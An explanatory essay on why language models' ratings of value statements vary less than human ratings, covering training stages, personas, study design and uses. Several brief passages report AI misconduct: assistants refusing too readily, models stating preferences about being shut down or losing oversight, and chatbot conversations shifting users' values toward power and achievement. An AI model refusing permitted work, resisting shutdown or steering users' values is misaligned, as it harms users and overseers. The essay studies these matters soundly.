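Even if the loss of variety arises in training, prompting may partly reverse it without new training. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified.

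This criticism applies less to the Olmo comparison, because every checkpoint answered the same prompts and the base model was the baseline. A shared assistant style could still make different ideas look alike. Ratings are simpler to compare because they don't need an embedding, and surveys provide human answers to the same questions.

### Survey answers at successive checkpoints

The closest existing test on ratings is by Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*. Ziaei described World Values Survey participants from 12 countries to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and to the three checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open assistant built on it. Each model answered six questions, with 10,000 answers in total at a temperature of 0. The table gives the SD of the models' answers divided by the SD of people's, and the share of answers that matched the real person's:

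| Checkpoint | SD ratio, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

Half of the spread disappeared in the imitation stage, and the later stages changed it little, similar to the Think line of Olmo 3. The loss was far greater for countries such as Nigeria, Ethiopia and Bangladesh than for Western ones, a difference not present in the base model.

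Part of what fine-tuning removed was error, so the base model's 1.22 doesn't measure human variety lost in training. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from the descriptions would have only about 0.31 of the human SD. The base model's answers varied far more than that, and they matched fewer people than a program that always gave each question's most common answer (52.6%). The models differed in their prompts as well as their training, since the base model received a plain text to complete and the others received a chat prompt. Fortier and colleagues' result with one cheerful sentence suggests that this difference could matter. The temperature was 0, so the figures describe differences between simulated people, not between repeated answers from the same one.

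Another of Ziaei's experiments shows the 55/45 mechanism. Ziaei trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding each answer according to the share of people in the relevant country who had given it. As in the best-guess account of simulated groups, the model gets the most reward by always giving the most common answer, not by matching the real distribution. On questions outside the training set, the SD ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

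Ordinary training on survey answers didn't restore the spread on new questions either. Training the same small model to imitate real answers lowered its spread from 0.73 to 0.68. Preference training on real answers lowered Tülu 3's spread from 0.64 to 0.50, while raising its exact matches to 57.9%. Raising the temperature to 1 only brought Tülu 3's spread to 0.51. Ziaei didn't test the imitation-trained model at that temperature, so it may have learned the right proportions of answers even though its answers at a temperature of 0 didn't show them.

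Bhatia and colleagues measured how models' opinions changed during training, but not how much their answers varied. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and repeatedly had them answer 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each written answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The models' opinions depended largely on the example replies they were trained to imitate, and often took shape early in training. In one dataset of GPT-3.5 conversations, 72% of the relevant replies were neutral, and a small Llama model trained on it became neutral on immigration much more often. The same model moved towards support when trained on another dataset, where 67% of the relevant replies were supportive. A model that tends to answer 3 could therefore be imitating an older assistant's caution rather than following a rule about neutrality.

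Standard preference data barely changed these opinions, because the preferred and rejected replies differed mostly in style. Bhatia and colleagues also built pairs of replies that took opposite sides. With these pairs, a common method called direct preference optimisation strongly amplified a position that the model already favoured but only partly established one that had been rare. Multiplying the model's earlier odds has this effect. Another method, PPO, hardly changed the opinions at all, so preference training can produce the near unanimity in the 55/45 example but does not have to.

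Two further results suggest that post-training doesn't explain all of the narrowing. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that the predictions of conventional statistical models of survey answers also vary too little. It also reports that removing safety training raised the ratio of simulated to human variance from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. In *SimBench* (2025), base models matched people's answers better than tuned models did on questions that divide people, but worse on questions where people agree. This pattern would appear if base models spread out their answers and tuned models concentrated theirs on every question, regardless of whether the question divides people.

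### A direct test on value statements

Ziaei collected ratings only from checkpoints answering as other people, while Bhatia and colleagues collected opinions without a persona, but as free text rather than ratings. No study seems to have had every checkpoint of one open model rate the same value statements in the same format without a persona.

A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to "reply with a number", but it can continue a form. The researcher writes a questionnaire page on which somebody has already rated a few unrelated statements, adds the statement about authority, and stops just before its rating. Every checkpoint gets the same page, and the researcher reads the probabilities of the five digits at a temperature of 1. The ratings already filled in should vary between versions of the page, since a model may copy them, and half of the versions should reverse the scale.

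Each post-trained checkpoint also answers the ordinary chat version. Comparing its form and chat answers isolates the effect of format from the effect of training, which is measured by comparing checkpoints on the same form. The base model also answers a version of the form that introduces the respondent as a helpful assistant. Suppose that, on forms, the SD is 1.3 for the base model without the introduction, 0.8 with it, 0.4 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 at the end of training. The prompt alone could then produce half of the total fall of 1.0, which would support Fortier and colleagues' account. If the introduction changed nothing and the SD dropped only after fine-tuning, the example replies would be the most likely cause.

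Before treating the spread of a base model's ratings as a range of opinions, researchers should check it by including statements in the questionnaire that nearly everybody accepts or rejects. If the model's ratings vary just as widely on those statements, it is guessing, and a narrower spread later in training partly reflects greater competence.

Tuning may narrow the ratings by changing how models choose numbers, regardless of what the numbers mean. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their tuned versions on choosing a number, a task that involves no opinion. All 15 spread their choices less evenly across the numbers from 1 to 30 after tuning, and one tuned model gave a single number a probability of 0.9996. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a tuned model that answered 5 in all 200 runs when its target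 was 70% fives and 30% fours. Every checkpoint should therefore also pick an arbitrary number from 1 to 5. If those choices narrow at the same stage and to the same degree as the ratings, the narrowing may have little to do with values.

Comparing checkpoints shows when the spread of ratings falls, but each training stage changes both the method and the data. To separate their effects, a researcher has to train the same base model twice with the same method, once on example replies that divide 55 to 45 on a set of statements and once on replies that divide 95 to 5. If the ratings follow the examples, including on statements the examples never mention, the data caused the narrowing. If both models' ratings are nearly unanimous, the cause is the method or something the base model had already learned.

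## Running the tests together in one study

The tests described so far used different statements, models and human samples, so a researcher can't add up their results to find how much of the gap each cause accounts for. That requires a crossed design, in which every kind of respondent uses every answer format.

Some published studies come close to running these tests together. Maier and colleagues collected both numbers and written answers from models given a shopper's description to play, but only written answers from models without one. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared World Values Survey answers with and without personas, but used only one format and didn't repeat any prompt. Song and Hong tried three changes one at a time, so their results can't show whether two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of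 their separate effects.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) has the fullest crossed design. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing human oversight, in five question formats, five times each. Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the format. The same calculation on simulated data with no format effect gave 28% on average, so most of the result is real. But the formats used different units, and Hung rescaled each model's scores to have the same spread in every format, which removes the differences in spread that a study of narrow ratings has to measure.

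### Statements, people and models

A workable study could use 20 statements and the opposite of each. Existing survey data should show that people disagree about 14 of the statements and widely share the other six, such as "It is wrong to torture an animal for fun". Comparing the ratings of a statement and its opposite separates an opinion from a tendency to agree. The six widely shared statements are a control for noise. People hardly differ on them, so if a change spreads out the model's ratings of these statements, the added spread doesn't reflect human disagreement.

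Three hundred people rate all 40 statements, and again four weeks later. They also explain some of their ratings in a sentence each and fill in a separate questionnaire about their lives and values. Their questionnaire answers, copied word for word as in Lee and Wang's study, become the personas. The researcher removes any answer that nearly repeats a test statement and shuffles the rest, because models rely heavily on such near-repeats.

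Each model then rates the statements in four conditions. The prompt either leaves the respondent unspecified or gives the persona of a real person, and the model answers either with a number or in words. A separate rater, who doesn't see the persona, converts each written answer into one whole number, because semantic similarity rating would add its own variance. The same rater converts the people's written answers, which shows whether the conversion itself narrows or widens the ratings.

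Every persona answers under three wordings of the instruction, twice under each. Without a persona, the model answers 100 times under each wording. This comes to 168,000 requests per model, fewer than the 210,000 answers that Suchecki and Florès collected from each of their models. Two repeats are enough to measure the variation between repeats, and further requests are better used for more wordings. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs*, asking one model five times with one prompt raised the reliability of the scores from 0.74 to 0.78, while asking two models once each with two prompts raised it to 0.88.

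### Dividing the gap

The figures in this example are invented. Each is the variance of single ratings of one statement under one wording, averaged over the contested statements. For people, this average is 1.44.

| Respondent | Answer in a number | Answer in words |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Real people's answers as personas | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The gap to divide is 1.44 − 0.04 = 1.40. Making both changes raises the model's variance by 0.86, but the contribution of each change depends on which is made first.

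| Order of the changes | Due to format | Due to respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Words first, then personas | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Personas first, then words | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.45 |

On average, format accounts for 0.41 of the gap (29%) and the respondent's identity for 0.45 (32%). The other 0.54 (39%) stays unexplained.

A researcher who made only one change at a time to the original prompt would find 0.32 for format and 0.36 for respondent, and would conclude that 0.72, more than half of the gap, was unexplained. Starting from the version with both changes and undoing one at a time would give 0.50 and 0.54, which add up to more than the 0.86 the changes produce together. The reason is an interaction:

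0.90 − 0.36 − 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.18

This 0.18 appears only when the model both answers in words and plays different people, perhaps because words can express finer differences once the respondents have different things to say. Averaging over the orders in which the two changes can be made assigns half of it to each change. Suchecki and Florès used the same rule, called a Shapley decomposition, to divide predictable variance among the 31 attributes in their personas. The rule is a fair way to split a joint effect, but the data give no reason to split it equally, so a study should also report the result for each order.

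The shares also depend on whether spread is measured as variance or standard deviation. The standard deviation is 1.20 for people and 0.20, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.95 for the four conditions. On this scale, format accounts for 36% of the gap and the respondent for 39%, leaving only 25% unexplained, and the interaction becomes slightly negative. Variance is the better choice because its parts add up, but a claim that words and personas reinforce each other would hold only for variance.

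### What the retest adds

One person's repeated answers would also vary less than those of 300 people, so the respondent's share is not a fault in the model. To estimate how much one person's answers vary, the researcher halves the squared difference between each person's two ratings, then averages the results over people. If this gives 0.44, lasting differences between people make up the other 1.00 of their variance of 1.44.

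The same calculation on the personas' repeated answers in words might split their 0.90 into 0.70 for lasting differences between personas and 0.20 for variation between a persona's repeated answers. Then 0.30 of the unexplained 0.54 would come from the personas differing too little from each other, and 0.24 from each persona's answers varying less across repeats than a person's do. A shortfall of the second kind is likely, because when Song and Hong generated answers for 200 personas three times, the variance within a persona was only a little over a third of what their statistical model of human answers implied. They had no human retest, and they caution that repeated generation can't replace one.

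### Whether the added variance follows real people

Because every persona comes from a real person, the researcher can check whether ratings that vary more are also more accurate. Suppose the personas' ratings correlate at 0.26 with the real people's ratings in both formats. Squaring 0.26 gives 0.07, and dividing by the people's retest correlation (1.00/1.44, or 0.69) to correct for the noise in their answers gives 0.10. People's lasting opinions therefore account for a tenth of the variance in the model's ratings, which is 0.04 of the 0.40 with numbers and 0.09 of the 0.90 with words. Using words instead of numbers adds 0.50 to the variance, but only 0.05 of that reflects people's lasting opinions. The rest is variation between repeats, or differences between personas that the real people don't share.

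The persona may not contain enough information for a much better match. To find out, the researcher can fit an ordinary statistical model to the same questionnaire answers and test it on people it wasn't fitted to. Such baselines are hard to beat. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored how closely simulated samples reproduced the overall pattern of employees' answers. The best of 37 language models scored 0.81, a statistical model fitted to other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the employees being simulated scored 0.89.

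### Moderation needs its own analysis

Moderation concerns where the ratings lie, not how widely they vary, so it can't receive a share of the 1.40.

The researcher therefore returns to the two conditions without a persona, works out the model's settled ratings from the pairs of opposites, and compares how far these and individual people's ratings are from the midpoint. Suppose the model's distance is 0.6 on contested statements, against 1.1 for a typical person, and 1.8 on widely shared statements, against 1.7. The model's ratings are then about as strong as people's on widely shared statements and milder only on contested ones. This supports the moderation explanation, provided the model also rejects extreme claims on both sides. If the distance on contested statements rose to 1.1 when the model answered in words, the number format would have made its opinions look mild.

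### Many answers from one model

Each persona supplies six ratings of a statement in each format, or 1,800 for all 300 personas. They are not 1,800 people. If ρ is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between personas, then r repeated answers from each of n personas estimate an average about as precisely as

n × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. For GPT-5-mini, Suchecki and Florès found a ρ of 0.825, which reduces the 1,800 to about 351. The authors of *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of cultural values, found a ρ of 0.997 over 30 calls, so 30 calls told them hardly more than one. They treated their 12 matched persona profiles, not the calls, as the units of replication.

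Without a persona, the problem is worse. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes treating 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 participants as a common error. At a variance of 0.04, those outputs would give the average rating a standard error of 0.006. But if equally good wordings of the instruction move the average by an SD of 0.3, the standard error with three wordings is about 0.17 (0.3 divided by the square root of 3). That is some 27 times larger, and extra runs can't reduce it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. In simulations, the usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that still depended on the choice of prompt and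 model. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) makes the related point that simulating more people reduces the simulation noise but not the mismatch between the model and the population.

For one statement in one condition, the rating of persona p under wording q in repeat r can be written as

rating = average + persona + wording + (persona × wording) + repeat

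Standard software for mixed models estimates a variance for each term, but it usually assumes that the variance between repeats is the same in all conditions. That assumption would be a serious mistake here, because the study tests whether the format changes that variance. The researcher should therefore fit each of the four conditions separately. The spread should exclude the wording term, since the people all read the same wording.

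The second repeat also makes it possible to separate the highest-order interaction from error. The design in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) could not do this because it had only one observation per combination of conditions. Some variance estimates may be negative, which a true variance cannot be. Hung sets these to zero, reports which ones they are, and interprets them as a sign that the design couldn't separate the effect from noise, not as proof that there is no effect.

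To get confidence intervals for the shares, the researcher can draw 300 people at random with replacement, recalculate the whole division, and repeat this a few thousand times. Each draw of a person includes both of their own ratings and all the ratings by their persona. The researcher should also resample the statements, keeping each one with its opposite. It is better to treat the models as a fixed list than as a sample of all possible models, so the conclusions apply only to the models tested.

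### Rules for mixed results

The researcher should fix the rules before collecting the model's answers, as Hung did. Song and Hong registered theirs after seeing the results of their original prompt but before trying any changes, and their rules allowed for a "partial recovery". The threshold of a tenth below is a judgement, and another study could choose a different one.

| Result | Conclusion |
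|---|---|
| A change closes at least a tenth of the gap in both orders, with an interval above zero | It is a cause of the narrow spread in that model |
| It does so in one order only | It matters mainly in combination with the other change |
| The variance rises, but little of the increase follows real people | The change widens the ratings without recovering people's opinions |
| The variance rises as much on widely shared statements as on contested ones | Most of the increase is probably noise |
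| A change lowers the variance | Its share is negative and should stay so in the report |
| The variance with both changes exceeds the human variance | The personas differ too much, and the gap is not "fully explained" |
| Models give different shares | Each model gets its own division, with no claim about models in general |

In the worked example, format meets the first rule, with 0.32 and 0.50, but it also meets the third, because only 0.05 of the added 0.50 follows real people's ratings. So asking for numbers narrows this model's ratings, but asking for words would still not make it a good substitute for the 300 people.

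Missing answers can undermine any of these conclusions. In Hung's study, Claude Opus 4.8 gave valid answers to only 63% of requests and refused 18%. Across all models, the share of valid answers ranged from 72% to 92% depending on the format. If a model refuses mostly when asked for a number, a format effect may only reflect which answers are missing. The researcher can check for this by recalculating the division using only the statements and personas with answers in all four conditions.

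### What to report

- All the statements, with their opposites and the human results that classed them as contested or widely shared.
- The human sample, the time between the two ratings, and the variance within and between people.
- The exact model versions, dates, temperature and reasoning settings, and every wording of the prompt.
- The source of the personas and the lines left out of them.
- The method of converting words into ratings, and how well it recovered the ratings of people who explained their own.
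- The share of refusals and unusable answers in each of the four conditions.
- The mean, variance and full distribution for each condition, with contested and widely shared statements apart.
- The division of the gap in both orders as well as on average, with intervals, for each model.
- The correlation with the matched people, next to that of a statistical model given the same information.
- The distance of the model's own ratings from the midpoint, next to that of individual people.
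- The decision rules, the date they were fixed, and any departure from them.

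## What narrow ratings mean for those who use them

Whether a narrow spread matters depends on what the ratings are for. A pollster who needs to know how many people reject the statement about authority learns almost nothing from 94 fours and 6 threes. But a parent who asks an assistant about the same statement on Monday and again on Friday can reasonably expect the same answer.

### Scoring agreement with human values

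Researchers often score a model's agreement with people by comparing average ratings. Suppose half of a population rates a statement 1 and the other half rates it 5. The average is 3, so a model that always answers 3 matches it perfectly, even though its answer is two points away from every person's rating.

Comparing the whole distributions exposes the mismatch. Santurkar and colleagues' scores were based on the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, the smallest average number of scale points by which answers have to move for the two distributions to match. On a five-point scale it is

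W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

where F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. In the example, F is 0.5 at all four points, while G is 0 at the first two and 1 at the last two. Each difference is 0.5, so W is 2. Dividing by the length of the scale, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does, gives 0.5 out of a possible 1. The table compares four models with the same divided population:

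| Model's answers | Difference in means | W |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Always 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 0 |

W is never smaller than the difference in means. If the means agree and W is still large, the answers must be distributed differently around the mean. But W alone doesn't show whether the spreads match. In the authority example, the assistant's distance from the people is 1.11, while a model that always answered 3 would be slightly closer, at 1.03, despite having no variation. A study should therefore report W alongside the means and standard deviations.

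The distance also needs to be compared with the distance between two samples of people, since these never match exactly. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), two halves of the human sample were 0.05 apart on a scale measuring belief in a just world. Models were 0.19 away from people on average, and most ways of setting them up gave distances between 0.04 and 0.36. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) notes that W requires the distances between answer options to be meaningful, which is only roughly true of agreement scales.

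In real data, models' average ratings can match people's even when individual people differ widely. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 Americans a Schwartz questionnaire and a set of everyday dilemmas in which each possible action expressed a different value. The models' average profile over the ten values correlated with the people's average at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the dilemmas. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while those between pairs of models were at least 0.99 on the dilemmas.

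Some of that human variety is noise, since each person answered only about 110 dilemmas and gave the same answer to repeated ones 69% of the time. Even so, on a score based on averages, the models would appear almost perfectly aligned with a group whose members sometimes have opposite priorities. Averages can still show whether a model leans towards, say, achievement or tradition, but not whether it represents the people who lean the other way.

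### Replacing survey respondents

Some surveys need only an average, which narrow ratings don't necessarily distort. The danger then is that the model's average is wrong. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, had six models play people from Britain, Argentina, the United States and China and answer 15 World Values Survey questions. They checked how often the average answer from a random sample of real people was closer to the population's average than the models' average was. One person's answer was closer in 47.5% of cases, the average of two people in 60.8%, of 16 people in over 86% and of 128 people in 97.6%.

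These percentages roughly indicate the size of the models' errors. If a model's average were always wrong by 0.6 of a human standard deviation, one person's rating would be closer to the true human average about 45% of the time, the average of two people's ratings 60% of the time, and the average of 16 people's ratings 98% of the time. The first two figures are close to the real ones, but the third is too high, probably because the models were almost right in some cases and badly wrong in others. A researcher without human data can't tell which cases are which.

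Making the simulated answers more varied wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the average. The questions were about economic views and wellbeing, including whether a household had gone without food, so they are an imperfect guide to value statements.

Narrow ratings distort comparisons between groups more directly, because narrow answers within each group can exaggerate the gap between groups, as in the churchgoers example. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how this affects a common business decision, choosing which group of people to target. They gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and to the World Values Survey. For each question and demographic trait, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then the gap between the highest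 and lowest shares.

In the typical comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the gap between groups 2.3 times as large as the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times as large on the World Values Survey. Across the four models, the typical gap was 1.3 to 4.7 times as large as the real one. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the highest in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the World Values Survey comparisons. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but Sonnet's differed by 74.

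The size of the usual inflation is less certain than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues took the human gaps from the full surveys but the models' gaps from about 100 simulated people per question, or about 14 per group if divided equally among the seven political groups. Even if the true share were 20% in every group, chance would typically put the highest and lowest groups nearly 30 points apart. A sample of 100 real people would also exaggerate gaps and often point to the wrong group as highest or lowest. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 74 points, and models also relied too heavily on persona details in the much larger European sample discussed earlier.

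Models did no better at predicting individuals' answers. On the World Values Survey, a table of the most common answers among people with the same demographics was right 39% of the time. Models that had to give a single answer were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate. On the American questions, the best model only matched the table.

The models reproduced the overall division of opinion much better when Chen and colleagues asked them for the probability of each answer. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. For Sonnet on the World Values Survey, the divergence fell from 0.274 to 0.037. But country, education and other traits still explained too much of the variation in Sonnet's answers, by about as much as before, so the groups were still caricatured.

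A wider spread can even make a simulation worse for some purposes. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, compared four models with a random forest, a conventional statistical method that had learned from other respondents' answers. The table shows their results for 10,935 Europeans' general attitudes to AI and digital technology, scored from 1 to 4:

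| Source of the answers | Typical error for one person | SD as a share of the human SD | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.25 |

The answers that varied least predicted individuals most accurately, as one would expect of good guesses. GPT-4.1 mini was worse at predicting individuals but came closest to the real distribution. Grok's answers varied more than people's and were the least accurate by both measures. Which of these models to use therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict individuals or describe a population. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also found that several models preserved much of the real order of age and education groups on the study's broader measures, so group comparisons don't always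 fail.

Even when models' answers vary less than people's, they often show an effect in the same direction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions with GPT-4 and other models from the same period. The models usually reproduced the effect, such as higher bids under one set of rules than another, but missed the extremes and the separate clusters in people's decisions. A researcher could use such a simulation to choose which experiment to run first.

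Using it to decide how many people to recruit would be a mistake. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

people per group = 16 × variance / difference²

If the model's SD were 0.55 times the human one, as in the Lithuanian audit, a researcher who used it to set a sample size would recruit only 30% of the people needed (0.55²), even if the model's estimate of the difference were correct. The chance of detecting the effect would fall from 80% to about a third. If that estimate were instead twice the true difference, the planned sample would shrink by another three quarters.

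Relationships between attitudes in simulated data are also unreliable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a prediction model to simulated employees and tested it on real ones. It did worse than predicting the average for everyone (an R² of −0.14), whereas a model fitted to human data had an R² of 0.28.

### Reading a model's own values

When a model gives a value statement a 5 in every run, this shows only that it reliably gives that answer to that prompt, even though the model looks firmly committed to the value. A firm commitment should also affect what the model does, especially when the value conflicts with something else the model favours.

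Contreras (2026) tested the first part of this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about assistants' habits, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave them to each of 25 models 30 times. The models' scores on five traits hardly changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965. Each model also answered 20 ordinary requests five times each, and 151 people rated a selection of the answers for the same traits.

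The models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to how people rated their behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). For caution, the trait people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but models that called themselves wordy wrote only slightly more words.

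Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The average of 0.09 is still far below that. A bigger limitation for research on values is that Contreras compared models with each other on their habits, so the results don't show whether a single model acts more often on the values it rates 5 than on those it rates 3.

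Huang and colleagues addressed that question more directly by comparing each value's score on the questionnaire with how often respondents chose actions expressing it. The correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. People's choices also depart from their stated values, so a weak correlation isn't enough to conclude that a model has no values. But it does mean that even ratings that vary little are a poor substitute for observing choices.

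Choices also reveal how strongly a model prefers one value to another. A researcher writing as Tim on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, used a published set of 43,960 chat questions that each bring two values into conflict. An automated grader had scored how much each model's answer expressed each value. Tim then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every value a strength θ and, leaving aside a correction for leading questions, predicts

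probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

GPT-4.1 mini had a strength of 1.71 for "dramatic craft" and −0.02 for "narrative restraint", which implies that it favors craft over restraint about 85% of the time. Grok-4's strengths were 3.69 and −3.41, which imply that it does so over 99.9% of the time. Both models might rate the importance of dramatic craft 5 in every run, and the ratings would not show that GPT-4.1 mini gives it up more readily.

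These rankings predicted choices on questions left out of the fitting with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 and 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. Tim also tested four of the more predictable models in longer conversations, using 20 pairs of values. The rankings did better than chance at predicting which value each model would favour, though they did less well for GPT-4.1 mini. They predicted differences between models for only some pairs of models. Adding a model's favourite values to borderline requests generally didn't make it less likely to refuse them.

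Twenty pairs are too few to settle how far such rankings generalise, and Tim calls the work an interim note. But the method suggests a sensible order for auditing a model's values, which is to treat a rating of 5 in every run as a prediction that the model will act on the value, and then to test that prediction in situations where doing so means giving something up.

### Giving advice to many people

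A person who asks friends for advice usually hears several opinions. If millions of people ask the same few assistants, a narrow range of answers could reduce the variety of reasons they hear. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with contributors to a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For each of 1,618 dilemmas, rewritten to disguise their source, the models gave as many verdicts as people had, with reasons.

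When people largely agreed, the models' verdicts did too. Across all the dilemmas, the share of verdicts calling the behaviour acceptable differed by about 25 percentage points between GPT models and people. Where people were almost evenly divided, the difference was about 34 points, and the models often gave mostly one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Any adviser who always sides with the majority will differ from the share of people who agree by 5 percentage points when 95% agree, and by 45 points when 55% do. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model's repeated verdicts don't reflect the split of opinion on the forum, but weak evidence that any one verdict was bad advice.

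This arithmetic doesn't explain why the models' reasons differ from people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in those reasons into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models drew on familiar human values but repeated them far more. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People more often mentioned inclusivity, communication and the welfare of children.

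Many people wrote the human explanations, so some extra variety is unavoidable, and Reddit users don't represent people in general. People and models also differed less within a single dilemma, where the average entropy was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, on a scale where 1 means all values appear equally often. Still, someone who asks a model about several family quarrels will probably hear about autonomy much more often than they would on the forum.

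Whether this changes users' own values is a separate question. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three dilemmas and answer a Schwartz questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 instead read a fixed text in which an AI set out the considerations.

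Relative to the readers, the conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests, compared with social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to achievement and power, while their ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

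All three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction, so switching between them might not have offset the influence. But the people who had used them didn't detectably converge on the same order of values or write more similar advice. Each person drew on their own conversation when writing advice. On the third dilemma, the strength of priorities varied less among these people than in the comparison group, but the direction of their priorities didn't vary less.

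With 50 people per group, Rahman and colleagues could have missed some convergence. The conversations also took longer than reading, so thinking for longer, rather than talking to the model, may have caused the shift. And because they didn't compare models with narrow and varied answers, the experiment can't show that narrowness was responsible. Still, it shows that advice can move many people the same way without making them alike, an effect researchers would have missed if they had looked only for convergence.

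### When steady answers are desirable

An assistant has good reasons not to imitate the spread of human opinion. Suppose it answered the question about authority by giving the answer of a randomly chosen person from the 100 in the opening example. Twelve in 100 users would be told that it strongly disagrees, and 15 that it strongly agrees. Each would see only one answer, so none would learn that people are divided. Anyone who asked twice might get contradictory advice even though the facts hadn't changed.

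A model that imitated the full range of people's opinions would also reproduce rare and ugly ones. If one person in a thousand approves of torturing animals, the model would express approval to about a thousand of every million users who asked. Consistent answers also make testing more useful, since a developer can check a model before release only if its later answers resemble the ones in the test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' concentrated values to alignment practices that deliberately make them stable, controllable tools. Developers' rules on contested opinions similarly aim to make models' behavior predictable to users.

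The case against uniformity is that when the steady answer is wrong, it misleads everyone who relies on it. Suppose 100 people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. About 20 people will get bad advice, and comparing notes may reveal the mistake. If all 100 consult the same adviser, the expected number is still 20, but either everyone gets bad advice or no one does, and if everyone does, they have no other advice that contradicts it.

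Adding randomness is a poor remedy for narrow ratings when people want advice. Russo and colleagues made their models' answers more varied by giving each run a set of values drawn from those that people mention on the topic. This improved the match with human judgments by 64%, which helps in simulating a forum. But for a person seeking advice, the verdict would depend partly on which values the software happened to draw.

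An assistant could instead give every user a similar answer that describes the range of views. For example, it could say that people disagree about teaching children respect for authority, explain the main reasons on each side, and ask about the user's situation. GPT-4.1 estimates fairly accurately how survey answers divide, which suggests that some models have enough information to do this. The answers would still be similar across repeated runs, and a direct rating might still be 4 every time, but the user would know that other answers are reasonable.

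An assistant can reasonably condemn cruelty in every conversation, or give two people with the same problem the same advice. Uniformity is a fault when the assistant presents one side of a divided question as the only reasonable view, or gives the same advice to people whose circumstances call for different advice. If the assistant is standing in for 300 survey respondents, uniformity is a fault even when every answer is sensible, because the survey is meant to find out how those people differ.
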